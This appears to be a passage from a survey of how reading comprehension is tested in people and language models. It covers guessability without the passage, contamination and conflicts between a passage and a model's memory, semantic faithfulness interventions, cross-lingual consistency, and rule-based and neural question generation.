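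Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, and Katz's group defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, stressing the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. That correlation seems weaker evidence than the scores themselves, because people who read well probably also know more and reason better about the options. The two scores would therefore correlate even if the ordinary test measured reading quite well.

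By then the College Board, which runs the SAT, was revising the test. For *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993), Powers and Wilson gave 350 high school juniors the new questions without the passages and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the full new test. Education Week (1994) reported that the juniors beat chance but did worse than the students who had read the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. If that was the largest gap, the passages helped surprisingly little. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60 percent of the revised items to be flawed.

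In 2006, Keenan and Betjemann reported the same problem in the Gray Oral Reading Test, which psychologists use to identify children with reading difficulties. A bright child who can barely read might answer enough questions from general knowledge to go undiagnosed. According to Hall and Tannebaum in *Test Review*, the publisher revised the questions for the 2012 edition to make them depend on the passages.

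### Measuring what the passage adds

Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, turned the passage-free test into a measure for single items. *Guessability* is the proportion of correct answers from people or models who have not seen the passage. *Answerability* is the proportion from those who have, provided they are good readers. The difference between them is the item's *text informativity*:

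> text informativity = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it

Suppose 20 good readers answer two questions about Marta's dough, each with three options, first without the passage and then with it.

| Item | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Text informativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the dough run over? | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 19 of 20 (0.95) | 0.15 |
| Where were the boots when it ran over? | 7 of 20 (0.35) | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 0.55 |

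People who have read the passage find the first item slightly easier than the second, but it is a much worse test of whether someone has read it. The figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for comprehension, because someone who has not seen a passage cannot have understood it. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19, for the first item and 0.90 ÷ 0.35, or 2.57, for the second. Starting from even odds, a right answer to the first item raises the probability of comprehension to 54 percent, and a right answer to the second raises it to 72 percent.

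Even these figures probably make the questions look like better tests of understanding than they are. A test-taker who has the passage but doesn't understand it can still match its words to those in the question, which someone without the passage can't do. "Where did Marta leave the dough?" would have high text informativity because the shelf is hard to guess, but anyone who searches for "Marta" and "dough" will find the answer in the first sentence. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) partly addresses this problem by distinguishing items that need no reading from those that need only a small part of the passage and those that need all of it. A passage-free test detects only the items that need no reading.

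Säuberli and Clematide tried their measure on German news texts for language learners, with six native speakers as test-takers. They scored each option separately as true or false. Average text informativity was 0.29 for items by professional writers, 0.26 for items by GPT-4 and 0.19 for items by Llama 2, though with only ten texts the first two are too close to separate. Items were easy to guess mainly when they asked about events people had already heard of, while the hard ones asked about the text itself, such as what it says about some topic. The native speakers also rated the quality of each item. They had been told to consider how guessable it was, but their ratings had no clear relation to this. Testing an item without the passage is therefore probably a better way to find out whether it is guessable than asking people's opinion.

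Current models can still answer many questions in this way. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages, models lost on average 43 percent of their accuracy on RACE, which would take them from about 91 percent to roughly 52 percent, about twice what random guessing would give. For QuALITY, the researchers had already removed the questions that at least two of three models could answer without the passage. On the remaining questions, models lost 56 percent of their accuracy, so a model that scored 80 percent with the passages would fall to about 35 percent. These averages include many small models, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering. Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from what the models learnt in training instead of from cues in the questions and options.

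How well a model scores without the passage depends largely on the format of the answer. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four small models without the passages. They correctly answered only 2 to 6 percent of the questions in the first version of SQuAD, where they had to produce a phrase. They got 36 to 61 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. They got 52 to 56 percent on SQuAD 2.0, but about half of its questions have no answer, so a model that always replies "unanswerable" would score about the same. BERT did this when Sugawara and his co-authors deleted the questions.

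Writers can make questions much harder to answer by guessing. *OKBench* (2025) automatically generates questions from recent news articles, and people got only 10 percent of them right before reading the article.

### What a model could have done and what it did

Almost all of this evidence is about test items. If a model answers a question correctly without the passage, the question doesn't require the passage, but the model may still use the passage when it has one. A baker who could have guessed why Marta's dough ran over may still have read the story carefully and answered from it. For a given right answer, we usually can't tell whether the model used the passage or answered without it.

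We can only partly tell whether models rely on the options alone by comparing their scores with and without the questions. In experiments by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, most models did far better on school science with the questions than without them, so they can't have been relying on the options alone. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, three models that answered without reasoning did nearly as well from the options as from the whole item, which makes it more likely that they were relying on the options in both cases. But similar scores could still come from different methods.

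Distracting sentences give better evidence about the model itself, because they can change its answer while it has the passage to read. If a system switches from Ilse Brandt to Oskar Lund, its first answer probably didn't come from a firm understanding of who repaired what. But a system that keeps to Ilse Brandt may only be using a more refined cue, for instance by also checking the word after "ferry".

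Failures are ambiguous as well. Sugawara and colleagues point out that if a model fails after a feature is removed, this shows only that this particular model needed the feature. A single success proves that a shortcut exists, but even many failures can't rule one out, because another model might find a way to answer without the feature.

If test makers removed every shortcut, it would not matter which ones a model tends to use. Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask for roughly this in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*. They say a valid test must have so few accidental cues that a system can come near human scores only by showing the abilities being tested. They know of no simple way to check whether a test meets this standard. They also reject the popular alternative of keeping only the questions that some current model gets wrong. This removes many items with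 easy cues, but it also removes items that the model got right by understanding them, so the test may no longer cover the skills those items needed.

Even a test without such cues would not be enough if its passages were about real people and events, because a model might have learned the answers elsewhere. Sugawara and colleagues therefore suggested testing models on fiction.

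## Whether the answers come from the text or from memory

A model that reads an article about Albert Einstein and gives 1879 as his year of birth may be answering from memory. Its training data may have included the test question with its answer, or the article without the question, or neither of these but many other pages that mention the year.

A reading test is contaminated if the model saw the test item or its source article in training. Knowing a fact from elsewhere, such as when Einstein was born, is not contamination, and models should retain such knowledge. But it affects a reading test in much the same way, because the model can answer without using the passage.

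### Signs that a model has met the material before

Anyone with a model's training data can search it for the test items. But the training data of commercial models is mostly secret, so outside researchers have to rely on indirect signs, as da Silva and Eicher (2026) note in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger checked whether a model could name the correct letter for a multiple-choice item when the options were blank, which is one sign that it has memorised the item.

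A researcher can test whether a model has seen a passage before by showing it an excerpt and checking whether it can identify the source. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tried this in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, using a test whose makers had changed the main characters' names in novels available online. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, still identified the original novels and picked out the changed names.

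Publication dates help too, since a model is unlikely to have learnt an article that appeared after its developer collected the training data. Da Silva and Eicher treat developers' stated cutoff dates as only a rough guide. A later update may have added newer articles, and an older article may never have been in the data.

An examiner can test whether a model can answer a factual question from memory by leaving out the passage, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the passage or its memory when it has both. To find out, the examiner needs a passage that contradicts the model's memory.

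### Changing a fact in the passage

Einstein was born in March 1879. This passage makes him five years older:

> Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in March 1874. In September 1905 he published the special theory of relativity.

| Question | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| According to the passage, when was Einstein born? | 1874 | 1879 |
| According to the passage, how old was he when he published the theory? | 31 | 26 |
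| According to the passage, where was he born? | Ulm | Ulm |

The question about Ulm can't show whether the model used the passage or its memory, because nobody altered that fact. A model that answers "1874" has used the passage but may not have understood it. The word-matching program that found Ilse Brandt in the passage about the ferry would never answer "1879" either, because it has no stored facts. The question about his age is a better test because the model has to combine the altered date with another one. An answer of "26" would show that it had relied on memory.

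Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote software to make such changes automatically. In a passage on the First World War, for example, it replaced Germany with Taiwan, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The main model was T5, a language model from Google, which the researchers had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. They kept only the questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

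> memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that matched neither version, and there were many of them. After training on Natural Questions, a large set of questions with Wikipedia passages, T5 rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. The ratio was 27.1 percent on test questions whose answers also appeared among the training questions, and 1.5 percent on the rest. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, it also rose with model size, from under 15 percent for the smallest T5 to at least 50 percent for the largest.

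T5 seems to have learned much of this behavior in training. The software that retrieved its training passages often returned ones without the answer, and the worse the retrieval, the more T5 later ignored the passage. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the familiar questions fell from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40 percent, so the model had become better at using passages in general.

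The automatic changes made some passages odd. People who marked the answer in the altered text chose the substituted answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the original answer in the original text. Using a single passage probably also exaggerated how often models answer from memory. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models received several passages, and when all of them contained the change, only 2 to 15 percent of answers came from memory.

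### Recent results on conflicts between passage and memory

T5 is long out of date, but Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in *MemoReason*. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions on each. They then made ten versions of each article, changing almost everything at once by inventing people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the versions coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the number of casualties and lifespans stayed plausible. A Claude model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

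| Model | Correct, real articles | Correct, invented versions | Wrong answers that gave the real-world fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |

The last column covers questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed. All nine models did worse on these questions with the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Yet hardly any of the wrong answers were the real-world facts, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply recalling answers instead of reading.

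The conclusion is probably right, but the test is easier than it looks. The questions also used the invented names, so little would prompt a model to recall Apollo. The researchers set up a better test of conflict between text and memory by replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the proportion replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered as the article became wholly fictitious. A text that mixes real and invented details about Apollo seems to be harder for a model than a wholly fictitious one.

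It is still unclear why familiar articles help. More reasoning didn't remove the advantage. GPT-OSS 20B did 3.1 points better on real articles at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points better at its highest.

Conflict with memory had an even smaller effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), where models wrote text from structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of it false. The main grader, a language model called Kimi K3 that the researchers chose for its agreement with people, rated text based on false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With another model as grader, the difference was three to four times as large, or at most about 0.2 points. This was a writing task, so it is only indirect evidence about reading.

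Studies disagree partly because some altered texts are more convincing than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts the swapped names used by Longpre's group with later work by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent false passages 96 percent of the time. It also cites an opposite failure from 2025, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7 percent when it also received a highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. A model that always follows the text can answer correctly about the Einstein passage, but false texts will easily mislead it.

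The kind of fact also affects whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the passage and the model's memory from contradictions within that memory, which can make a model answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Facts that change over time, or that people dispute, are likely to produce such contradictions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages influenced models' answers least on these facts.

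### Deleting or reversing the evidence

A more general standard than following a changed name is semantic faithfulness, which Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) define in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*. The idea is that the meaning of a text should cause the model's answers. In slightly simplified form, a model is faithful to a text *T* if

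- it gives answer *A* to question *Q* exactly when *T* supports *A* as an answer to *Q*
- it gives the same answer to *Q* and *Q′* whenever the two questions are equivalent, given *T*.

So if someone changes *T* until it no longer supports *A*, a faithful model stops giving *A*. Chaturvedi and colleagues used deletion interventions, which remove the evidence for the answer, and negation interventions, which rewrite the evidence so that the answer reverses.

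One of their stories is about a kitten called Cotton, who lives in a barn. When asked whether Cotton lived alone, a model called XLNet correctly answered "no". It still answered "no" after the researchers deleted the sentence that says she wasn't alone.

The researchers tested XLNet and two other models of the same generation, BERT and RoBERTa, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about stories. For the negation interventions, they chose 275 yes-or-no questions and rewrote the evidence by hand. The table gives results for the large version of each model and for text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model tested without special training on CoQA.

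| Model | Original answer, evidence present | Original answer, evidence deleted | Yes-or-no, original text | Yes-or-no, reversed text | Both texts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.1% | 57.8% | 84.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa | 77.3% | 55.7% | 94.2% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| XLNet | 78.5% | 44.3% | 90.2% | 68.7% | 59.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 28.0% | 94.2% | 61.5% | 56.7% |

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet still gave the original answer in about half of all cases after the evidence for it was deleted. Part of this result comes from the experiment's set-up. These models can usually answer only by copying a phrase from the text, so if the deletion also removed the answer, the researchers put it back at the end. One of their examples reads "Alan works in an office. park." A model asked where Alan goes after work might well choose the stray word "park".

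RoBERTa seems to have done that. On HotpotQA, another test, it gave the original answer more often after the deletion (70 percent) than before (64.5 percent). When the researchers put the answer inside a complete sentence instead, the figure fell to 18.4 percent. BERT's figure hardly changed, so the stray word can't be the full explanation.

The models had also had little chance to learn to answer "unknown", which was the correct answer to about 1 percent of CoQA's training questions and none of HotpotQA's. When the researchers added texts with deleted evidence to the training data, the models gave the original answer in only 5 to 6 percent of the CoQA cases where the evidence had been deleted, and they did nearly as well as before on intact stories.

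Deleting a sentence from the text is not a clean test of memory. If we delete the sentence in which Marta's brother lights the stove, a sensible reader may still say that the dough ran over because it rose, since dough rises when left standing. XLNet can hardly have remembered where a fictional kitten lived, so it may have been guessing or relying on a surface cue elsewhere in the story.

Reversing the evidence makes a lucky guess less likely. Accuracy fell by about 20 points for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and the extra training that had helped with deletion made no real difference. The models mostly answered correctly when the researchers had only added or removed "not", but that was enough to reverse the evidence in only about 10 percent of the CoQA cases. The other cases needed subtler rewriting. In one story, a kicked-in door became an open door, so the killers might have been invited in.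 The expected answer to whether anyone had broken into the house changed from "yes" to "no", though a careful reader might say that the new text doesn't settle the question.

Results on MemoReason suggest that current models are much better at noticing that evidence is missing. Its 12 questions per article appear to combine four kinds of question with three kinds of answer, one of which is that the article doesn't say. If a third of the questions have that answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have handled at least 87 percent of them correctly on the real articles, because it got only 4.3 percent of all questions wrong. Questions written to have no answer differ slightly from questions whose evidence someone has cut out, but text-davinci-003 did too much worse for its results to be a guide to models in 2026.

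### Novels too new to be remembered

An altered text always leaves some doubt about whether the model recognised the original. Karpinska's group avoided this problem by using newly published novels. They asked 23 readers to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about books they had read, and collected 1,001 pairs about 67 books. The books averaged nearly 100,000 words, and all but four were from 2023 or 2024.

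One pair of claims on the website of the NoCha test is about Nusis, a character in *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that, despite her skills, she cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the key is actually a cure for poisoning, so a reader who hasn't followed the plot would find it hard to tell which claim is true.

The model receives the whole book with one claim at a time, and scores a point only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time. A model that calls every claim true scores zero, which helps explain how some models scored below chance.

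GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4 percent. None of the openly available models beat chance. Human readers of six of the books agreed with the intended label on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4 percent. If their errors were independent, they would get about 95 percent of pairs right. The models averaged 59.8 percent on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, and 41.6 percent on those that required reasoning over the whole book. Even when the models labelled a claim correctly, their explanations were often wrong.

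Those scores are from 2024, and models have since become far better at long texts. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 95.5 percent on QuALITY is one indication, although QuALITY's passages are much shorter than novels. Running NoCha again on the same books would not settle the matter either, because a model's training data may well now include novels from 2023, or at least reviews and summaries of them. Karpinska and colleagues foresaw this, so they kept the claims about the new books private and promised to add newer books. Without those additions, a high score today would mean less than it did in 2024.

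### The same content in other words and languages

Another approach is to reword the question without changing its meaning. Someone who has understood that a blue car stood in front of a red house can answer both "Was the car red?" and "Was there a red car?" When Chaturvedi and colleagues reworded questions this way, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 77.3 percent. Text-davinci-003 made no outright mistakes on the reworded questions, but in 14 cases it replied "not necessarily" instead of "no". That is arguably the better answer, because the text doesn't rule out another car that was red.

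In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) turned this into a general method based on an idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" present the planet Venus in different ways, and someone who knows that both refer to Venus should give the same answers about either. The researchers had GPT-3.5 reword or translate a question, then compared its answers to the two versions. Because the model itself produced the second version as an equivalent of the first, it should answer both the same way. The score is the proportion of questions on which the answers agree, whether or not they are right. For example, a model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German counts as consistent, even though both answers are wrong.

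GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even about simple facts. Ohmer and colleagues concluded that its understanding was still far from human. Consistency would be weaker evidence for understanding than inconsistency is against it, since a model can be perfectly consistent by recalling the same fact in every language.

Da Silva and Eicher changed only the language of the passage. They used professional translations of 150 articles, covering English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, and gave five models the same questions. The questions and answers were always in English. For the harder questions, they scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words overlapped with those of a reference answer.

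The average score was 0.456 with English passages and 0.078 lower with the 16 other languages, a loss of about 17 percent. This is some evidence that the models were using the passages, because the language of a passage would hardly affect the score of a model that answered from memory. The loss was slightly larger for articles that appeared after a model's stated cutoff, as we would expect if memory had reduced the loss on older articles.

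It is less clear that the whole loss comes from worse comprehension. The score was 0.061 lower with Portuguese passages than with English ones, even though models have plenty of Portuguese training data, so most of the gap appears as soon as the passage isn't in English. One likely reason is that a model can reuse the wording of an English passage, and answers score higher when their words match the English reference answer. The gap was also largest on questions that asked for facts stated in the text or required combining facts, where copying helps most. But some of the difference is real, because people who compared pairs of answers without knowing where they came from preferred the one from the language with more resources in 61.6 percent of the cases where they had a preference.

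The most demanding recent test of consistency is in *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper from Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four that vary the names, order or layout but keep the task the same. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, 16 correct answers in all. If a model gets just one of its 24 answers in a family wrong, that family counts for a third of a point instead of a full point.

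| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time. Repeating a question made almost no difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, which got the same question right four times in a row in 97.5 percent of cases. The drop came from the variants. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had exactly one question that the model did not always answer correctly, while it got the other three right every time. This makes it hard to infer a general ability from one right answer, because the model may still fail a closely related question.

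This doesn't mean the models understand less than people do. Human volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single try, a lower score than any of the five models got, and nobody tested them on repeats or variants. A person who made independent errors at that rate would get four questions in a row right only 68 percent of the time. The test also included only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so it is harder for models than a fair sample of easy questions would be.

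More than half of the questions included an image, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception rather than reading. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83 to 97 percent of the time.

A smaller group of errors, 8 percent of the wrong answers, bears directly on memory. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that the question had changed. They make up less than 1 percent of all answers, and a language model classified them, with only spot checks by people. But the mistake is the same as answering "1879" when the passage says 1874, and models from late 2026 still make it.

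### When readers should use what they know

People make this mistake too. Kelly and colleagues report that three of four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. But human comprehension also depends on prior knowledge. Readers of the story about Marta had to know that dough rises, and knowing cricket makes a match report easier to follow. So it would be unfair to penalize a model for doing better on a passage about Apollo than on one about an invented space programme, or to demand that it answer from the passage alone.

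Using memory to fill in what a text leaves out is part of understanding it, but memory shouldn't override or replace what the text says. Suppose the story said instead that Marta had forgotten the yeast and the cat had knocked the bowl over. A reader who explained the mess by the warmth of the stove would be using a true fact about dough but would have misunderstood the story. A good test therefore has to change the text so that the usual explanation is wrong, and check whether the answer changes too.

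Even when a passage contradicts what a model has learned, answering from memory may be reasonable. When Longpre and colleagues used software to replace a number in the passage with the name of a person, place or organisation, T5 gave the remembered number at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. The researchers point out that a model may have good reason to doubt such a text. The right answer also depends on whether the question is about the facts ("When was Einstein born?") or about the passage ("When was he born, according to the passage?"). A model that replies that the passage gives 1874 but the correct year is 1879 has distinguished the two, which neither year alone would show. A marking program that requires an exact match would still count that reply as wrong.

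## Questions made from grammar and templates

The shortcuts described so far lead to right answers. Questions have shortcuts too, and the best-known illustration is a sentence that Ingraham (1903), in *Swain School Lectures*, made up to show how far people can reason with words alone:

> The gostak distims the doshes.

C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards made the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes" famous by quoting it in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923). Nobody knows what a gostak is, but Ingraham pointed out that if the sentence is English, we know that the doshes are distimmed by the gostak and that one distimmer of doshes is a gostak. If someone adds that the doshes are galloons, we also know that the gostak distims some galloons.

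A reader who can work this out can also ask what the gostak distims and what distims the doshes, and can answer both questions correctly. Such a reader knows that the gostak does something to the doshes and that there is more than one dosh. In Kintsch and van Dijk's notation, the reader has the proposition (DISTIM, GOSTAK, DOSHES), which belongs to the textbase. But the reader has no situation model, and can't say whether distimming hurts, how long it takes, or whether a gostak could distim anything other than doshes.

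The same reader can ask "Why does the gostak distim the doshes?" This sounds more thoughtful, but the reader couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. So asking a question sometimes takes less understanding than answering one, contrary to the idea that a good question is a stronger sign of understanding than a good answer. Ingraham thought people often talk like this for whole paragraphs, using words as "substitutes for thoughts".

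### A question generator built from rules

*Good Question! Statistical Ranking for Question Generation* (Heilman and Smith, 2010) describes a program that turns sentences into questions in much the same way. The program relies on a parser, software that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The table shows the program's main steps applied to an ordinary sentence and a nonsensical one.

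| Step | Ordinary sentence | Nonsense sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a sentence | During the afternoon, her brother lit the stove. | During the afternoon, the gostak distimmed the doshes. |
| Simplify it | Her brother lit the stove. | The gostak distimmed the doshes. |
| Choose an answer phrase | the stove | the doshes |
| Pick a question word for it | what | what |
| Remove the answer phrase and split the verb | her brother did light | the gostak did distim |
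| Swap the subject and "did" | did her brother light | did the gostak distim |
| Put the question word in front | What did her brother light? | What did the gostak distim? |

The parser has to infer from position and ending that "distimmed" is probably a verb. Choosing between "who" and "what" takes a little knowledge of the world, so the program uses another tool to label people, places and organisations. That tool could not determine whether a gostak is a person.

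One sentence can produce many questions, and most of them are bad, so the program ranks them. Heilman and Smith had students mark the faults in 2,807 questions, and used these ratings to train a formula:

> probability that a question is acceptable = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is a weighted sum of 187 features, such as the question's length, its number of pronouns and whether it contains "not". They then tested the ranking on 428 other questions.

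| Students' verdict | All questions | Top-ranked fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 27.3% | 52.3% |
| Does not make sense | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| Vague | 19.6% | 7.0% |
| Ungrammatical | 14.0% | 10.5% |

Ranking removed most of the nonsensical questions, although none of the 187 features represents what the article describes. The students judged the questions, and the formula captured which grammatical features went with their approval. Almost half of the top fifth was still unacceptable, and the program produced questions such as "Who was the investment?", which nobody who had followed the article would ask. In 2010, a long run of sensible questions would therefore have been fair evidence that a program like this one hadn't produced them.

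### Generators that learn from examples

*Learning to Ask* (Du, Shao and Cardie, 2017) replaced the rules with a neural network trained on 70,484 pairs, each consisting of a Wikipedia sentence and a question someone had written about it for SQuAD. The network converts the sentence into numbers and generates the question one word at a time, giving more weight at each step to the parts of the sentence that seem most relevant.

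Its questions differ more from the text's wording. It produced "when did income inequality fall in the us?" from a long sentence about income inequality in the United States, while Heilman and Smith's program produced a garbled question beginning "where did income inequality do fall". Four English speakers rated questions about 100 sentences from 1 to 5 and ranked them, with ties allowed.

| Source of the questions | Naturalness | Difficulty | Ranked best |
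|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2.95 | 1.94 | 20.2% |
| Neural network | 3.36 | 3.03 | 38.4% |
| People | 3.91 | 2.63 | 66.4% |

The network's questions seemed harder than the ones people wrote, but this may not mean they were better, since a question can also be hard to answer because it is confused. Given a sentence about how the rainforest had survived the glacial periods, allowing many species to survive and evolve, the network generated a question about why "the birds" still grow during glacial periods. Du and colleagues suggest that this question is more challenging because the reader must realise that birds are a kind of species. But the sentence mentions neither birds nor their growth.

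Du and colleagues also examined 346 of the human-written questions to see how much of the text their writers had needed. A single sentence was enough for 70 percent of them, and about 20 percent needed more of the paragraph. So most of these questions, though written by people, don't show that the writer followed the paragraph.

### Stock questions

Grammatical rules mostly produce questions about what a sentence states, but deeper-sounding questions can come from a list of templates. Labutov, Basu and Vanderwende (2015), in *Deep Questions without Deep Understanding*, sorted texts into a small number of categories, had online workers write question templates for those categories, and ranked the templates by how well they might suit a new text. They report that this produces relevant, high-level questions about Wikipedia articles without a full representation of what the articles mean.

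A language model doesn't need a separate list, because its training data contain plenty of exam papers and study guides. If a user asks it for questions about a chapter on the Thirty Years' War, it could produce these from the title alone:

- What were the main causes of the war?
- How did the war affect civilians?
- Why do historians consider the Peace of Westphalia significant?

The question about Westphalia also draws on what the model learned in training, since the title doesn't mention the treaty. All three are good questions that a history teacher might set, but most chapters on the war would answer them, so they are very weak evidence that the model used this one.

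### Swapping the passage

One way to check for this is to swap the passage. An examiner has the model write questions about one chapter, then gives them to people who have read only a different chapter on the same war. These people decide which of the questions fit the chapter they have read. Other people do the same with the original chapter, and the examiner calculates

> passage specificity = share of questions that fit the original − share that fit the substitute

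If 90 percent of the questions fit the original and 70 percent fit the substitute, the specificity is only 0.2. Specificity measures for questions roughly what text informativity measures for answers. An examiner could also apply it to the questions that models write in the ELOQUENT lab's Sensemaking task.

A different text on the same topic exposes stock questions, but not questions made by grammar. Those repeat words from the original, so they rarely fit anything else. To catch them, the substitute has to keep most of the wording and change what happens. Here are two substitutes for the story about Marta:

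- **Different text:** Pavel leaves some dough by a sunny window and comes home to find it all over the sill.
- **Different events:** The story about Marta stays the same up to her return, but then she finds that her brother has knocked the bowl down with one of his boots.

| Question | Original | Different text | Different events |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the story show about leaving dough unattended? | Fits | Fits | Fits |
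| What did her brother light to dry his boots? | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| How did her brother get dough on his boots without touching the bowl? | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The question about getting dough on the boots is hard to think of without working out that the stove warmed the dough and that the boots were underneath it. The other two questions take much less working out.

A writer who understands a passage can still score low on this check, which measures how much the questions reveal about the writer's understanding. Someone who has understood a chapter on a war may ask about its causes because the causes matter, but that question reveals very little.

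### Questions that are harder to produce this way

Some questions are harder to get from grammar or a list because they connect things that the passage leaves unconnected.

Questions about unstated causes can be evidence of understanding. To ask how lighting a fire to dry some boots made them dirty, the writer has to supply a link that no sentence in the story states. The form of such a question doesn't show understanding by itself, since anyone can put "why did" in front of a statement.

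Contradictions in a text can also help distinguish stock questions from questions that depend on its content. Suppose a chapter reports that a garrison had run out of gunpowder and, three pages later, that its cannon fired all night. "Does the author contradict himself?" is a stock question that could be asked about any text, but to ask "What were they firing with?" the writer must notice that the two statements conflict and know that cannon need powder.

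Asking what an author has left out is difficult for a different reason. Every text leaves out almost everything, so the questioner has to find an omission that matters. The story about Marta doesn't give the colour of the bowl, but readers don't need it. "Whose point of view is missing?" could be asked about nearly any history chapter, so it shows little understanding until the questioner names someone whose absence changes the account.

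Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, tested whether GPT-4o could write questions that require particular inferences. They gave it ten short encyclopaedia passages, with worked examples from other passages, and asked for three types of question:

- *pronominal bridging*, where a pronoun links the sentences that the reader needs
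- *text-connecting*, where the reader has to connect two stated facts, usually through a noun phrase
- *gap-filling*, where the reader has to add general knowledge.

The three researchers judged 93.8 percent of the 357 questions good enough to use in schools, but only 42.6 percent were of the type they had asked for. The most successful prompt produced the requested type 60 percent of the time for gap-filling questions, 53.3 percent for pronominal bridging and 24.1 percent for text-connecting. More than a third of the questions from that prompt needed little or no inference.

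GPT-4o did best on gap-filling questions, which are about what the passage leaves unsaid, but these can be written from general knowledge. One that the researchers rated highly was about which organisms play a crucial role in removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Anyone who knows about photosynthesis could write or answer it without the passage. Text-connecting questions depend more on how a particular text fits together, and the researchers had found them hard to write themselves.

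GPT-4o's explanations of its questions were worse than the questions. When the prompt asked for explanations, Ma and colleagues found only 37 percent adequate. GPT-4o's explanation for "Where can people buy doughnuts?" was that doughnuts and doughnut shops are "linked thematically".

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even experts find the question types hard to apply. The raters agreed on the type only about 70 percent of the time before they reconsidered the cases where one rater had disagreed with the other two. The overall mix of types in GPT-4o's questions was close to that of 192 items experts wrote for a real test. GPT-4o could evidently produce a normal range of reading questions, but it was much less able to produce a particular type on request.

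### Comparing model-written and human-written questions

Tests on pupils can reveal differences that expert ratings miss. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared model-written and human-written multiple-choice reading questions in Portuguese for elementary pupils. It found that the models' questions were about as well formed as the human ones, and that both sets included some with ambiguous answers. But the wrong options that people wrote attracted pupils more. Writing a tempting wrong option requires some idea of how a reader might misunderstand the text, so this difference may matter more than how well formed the questions are.

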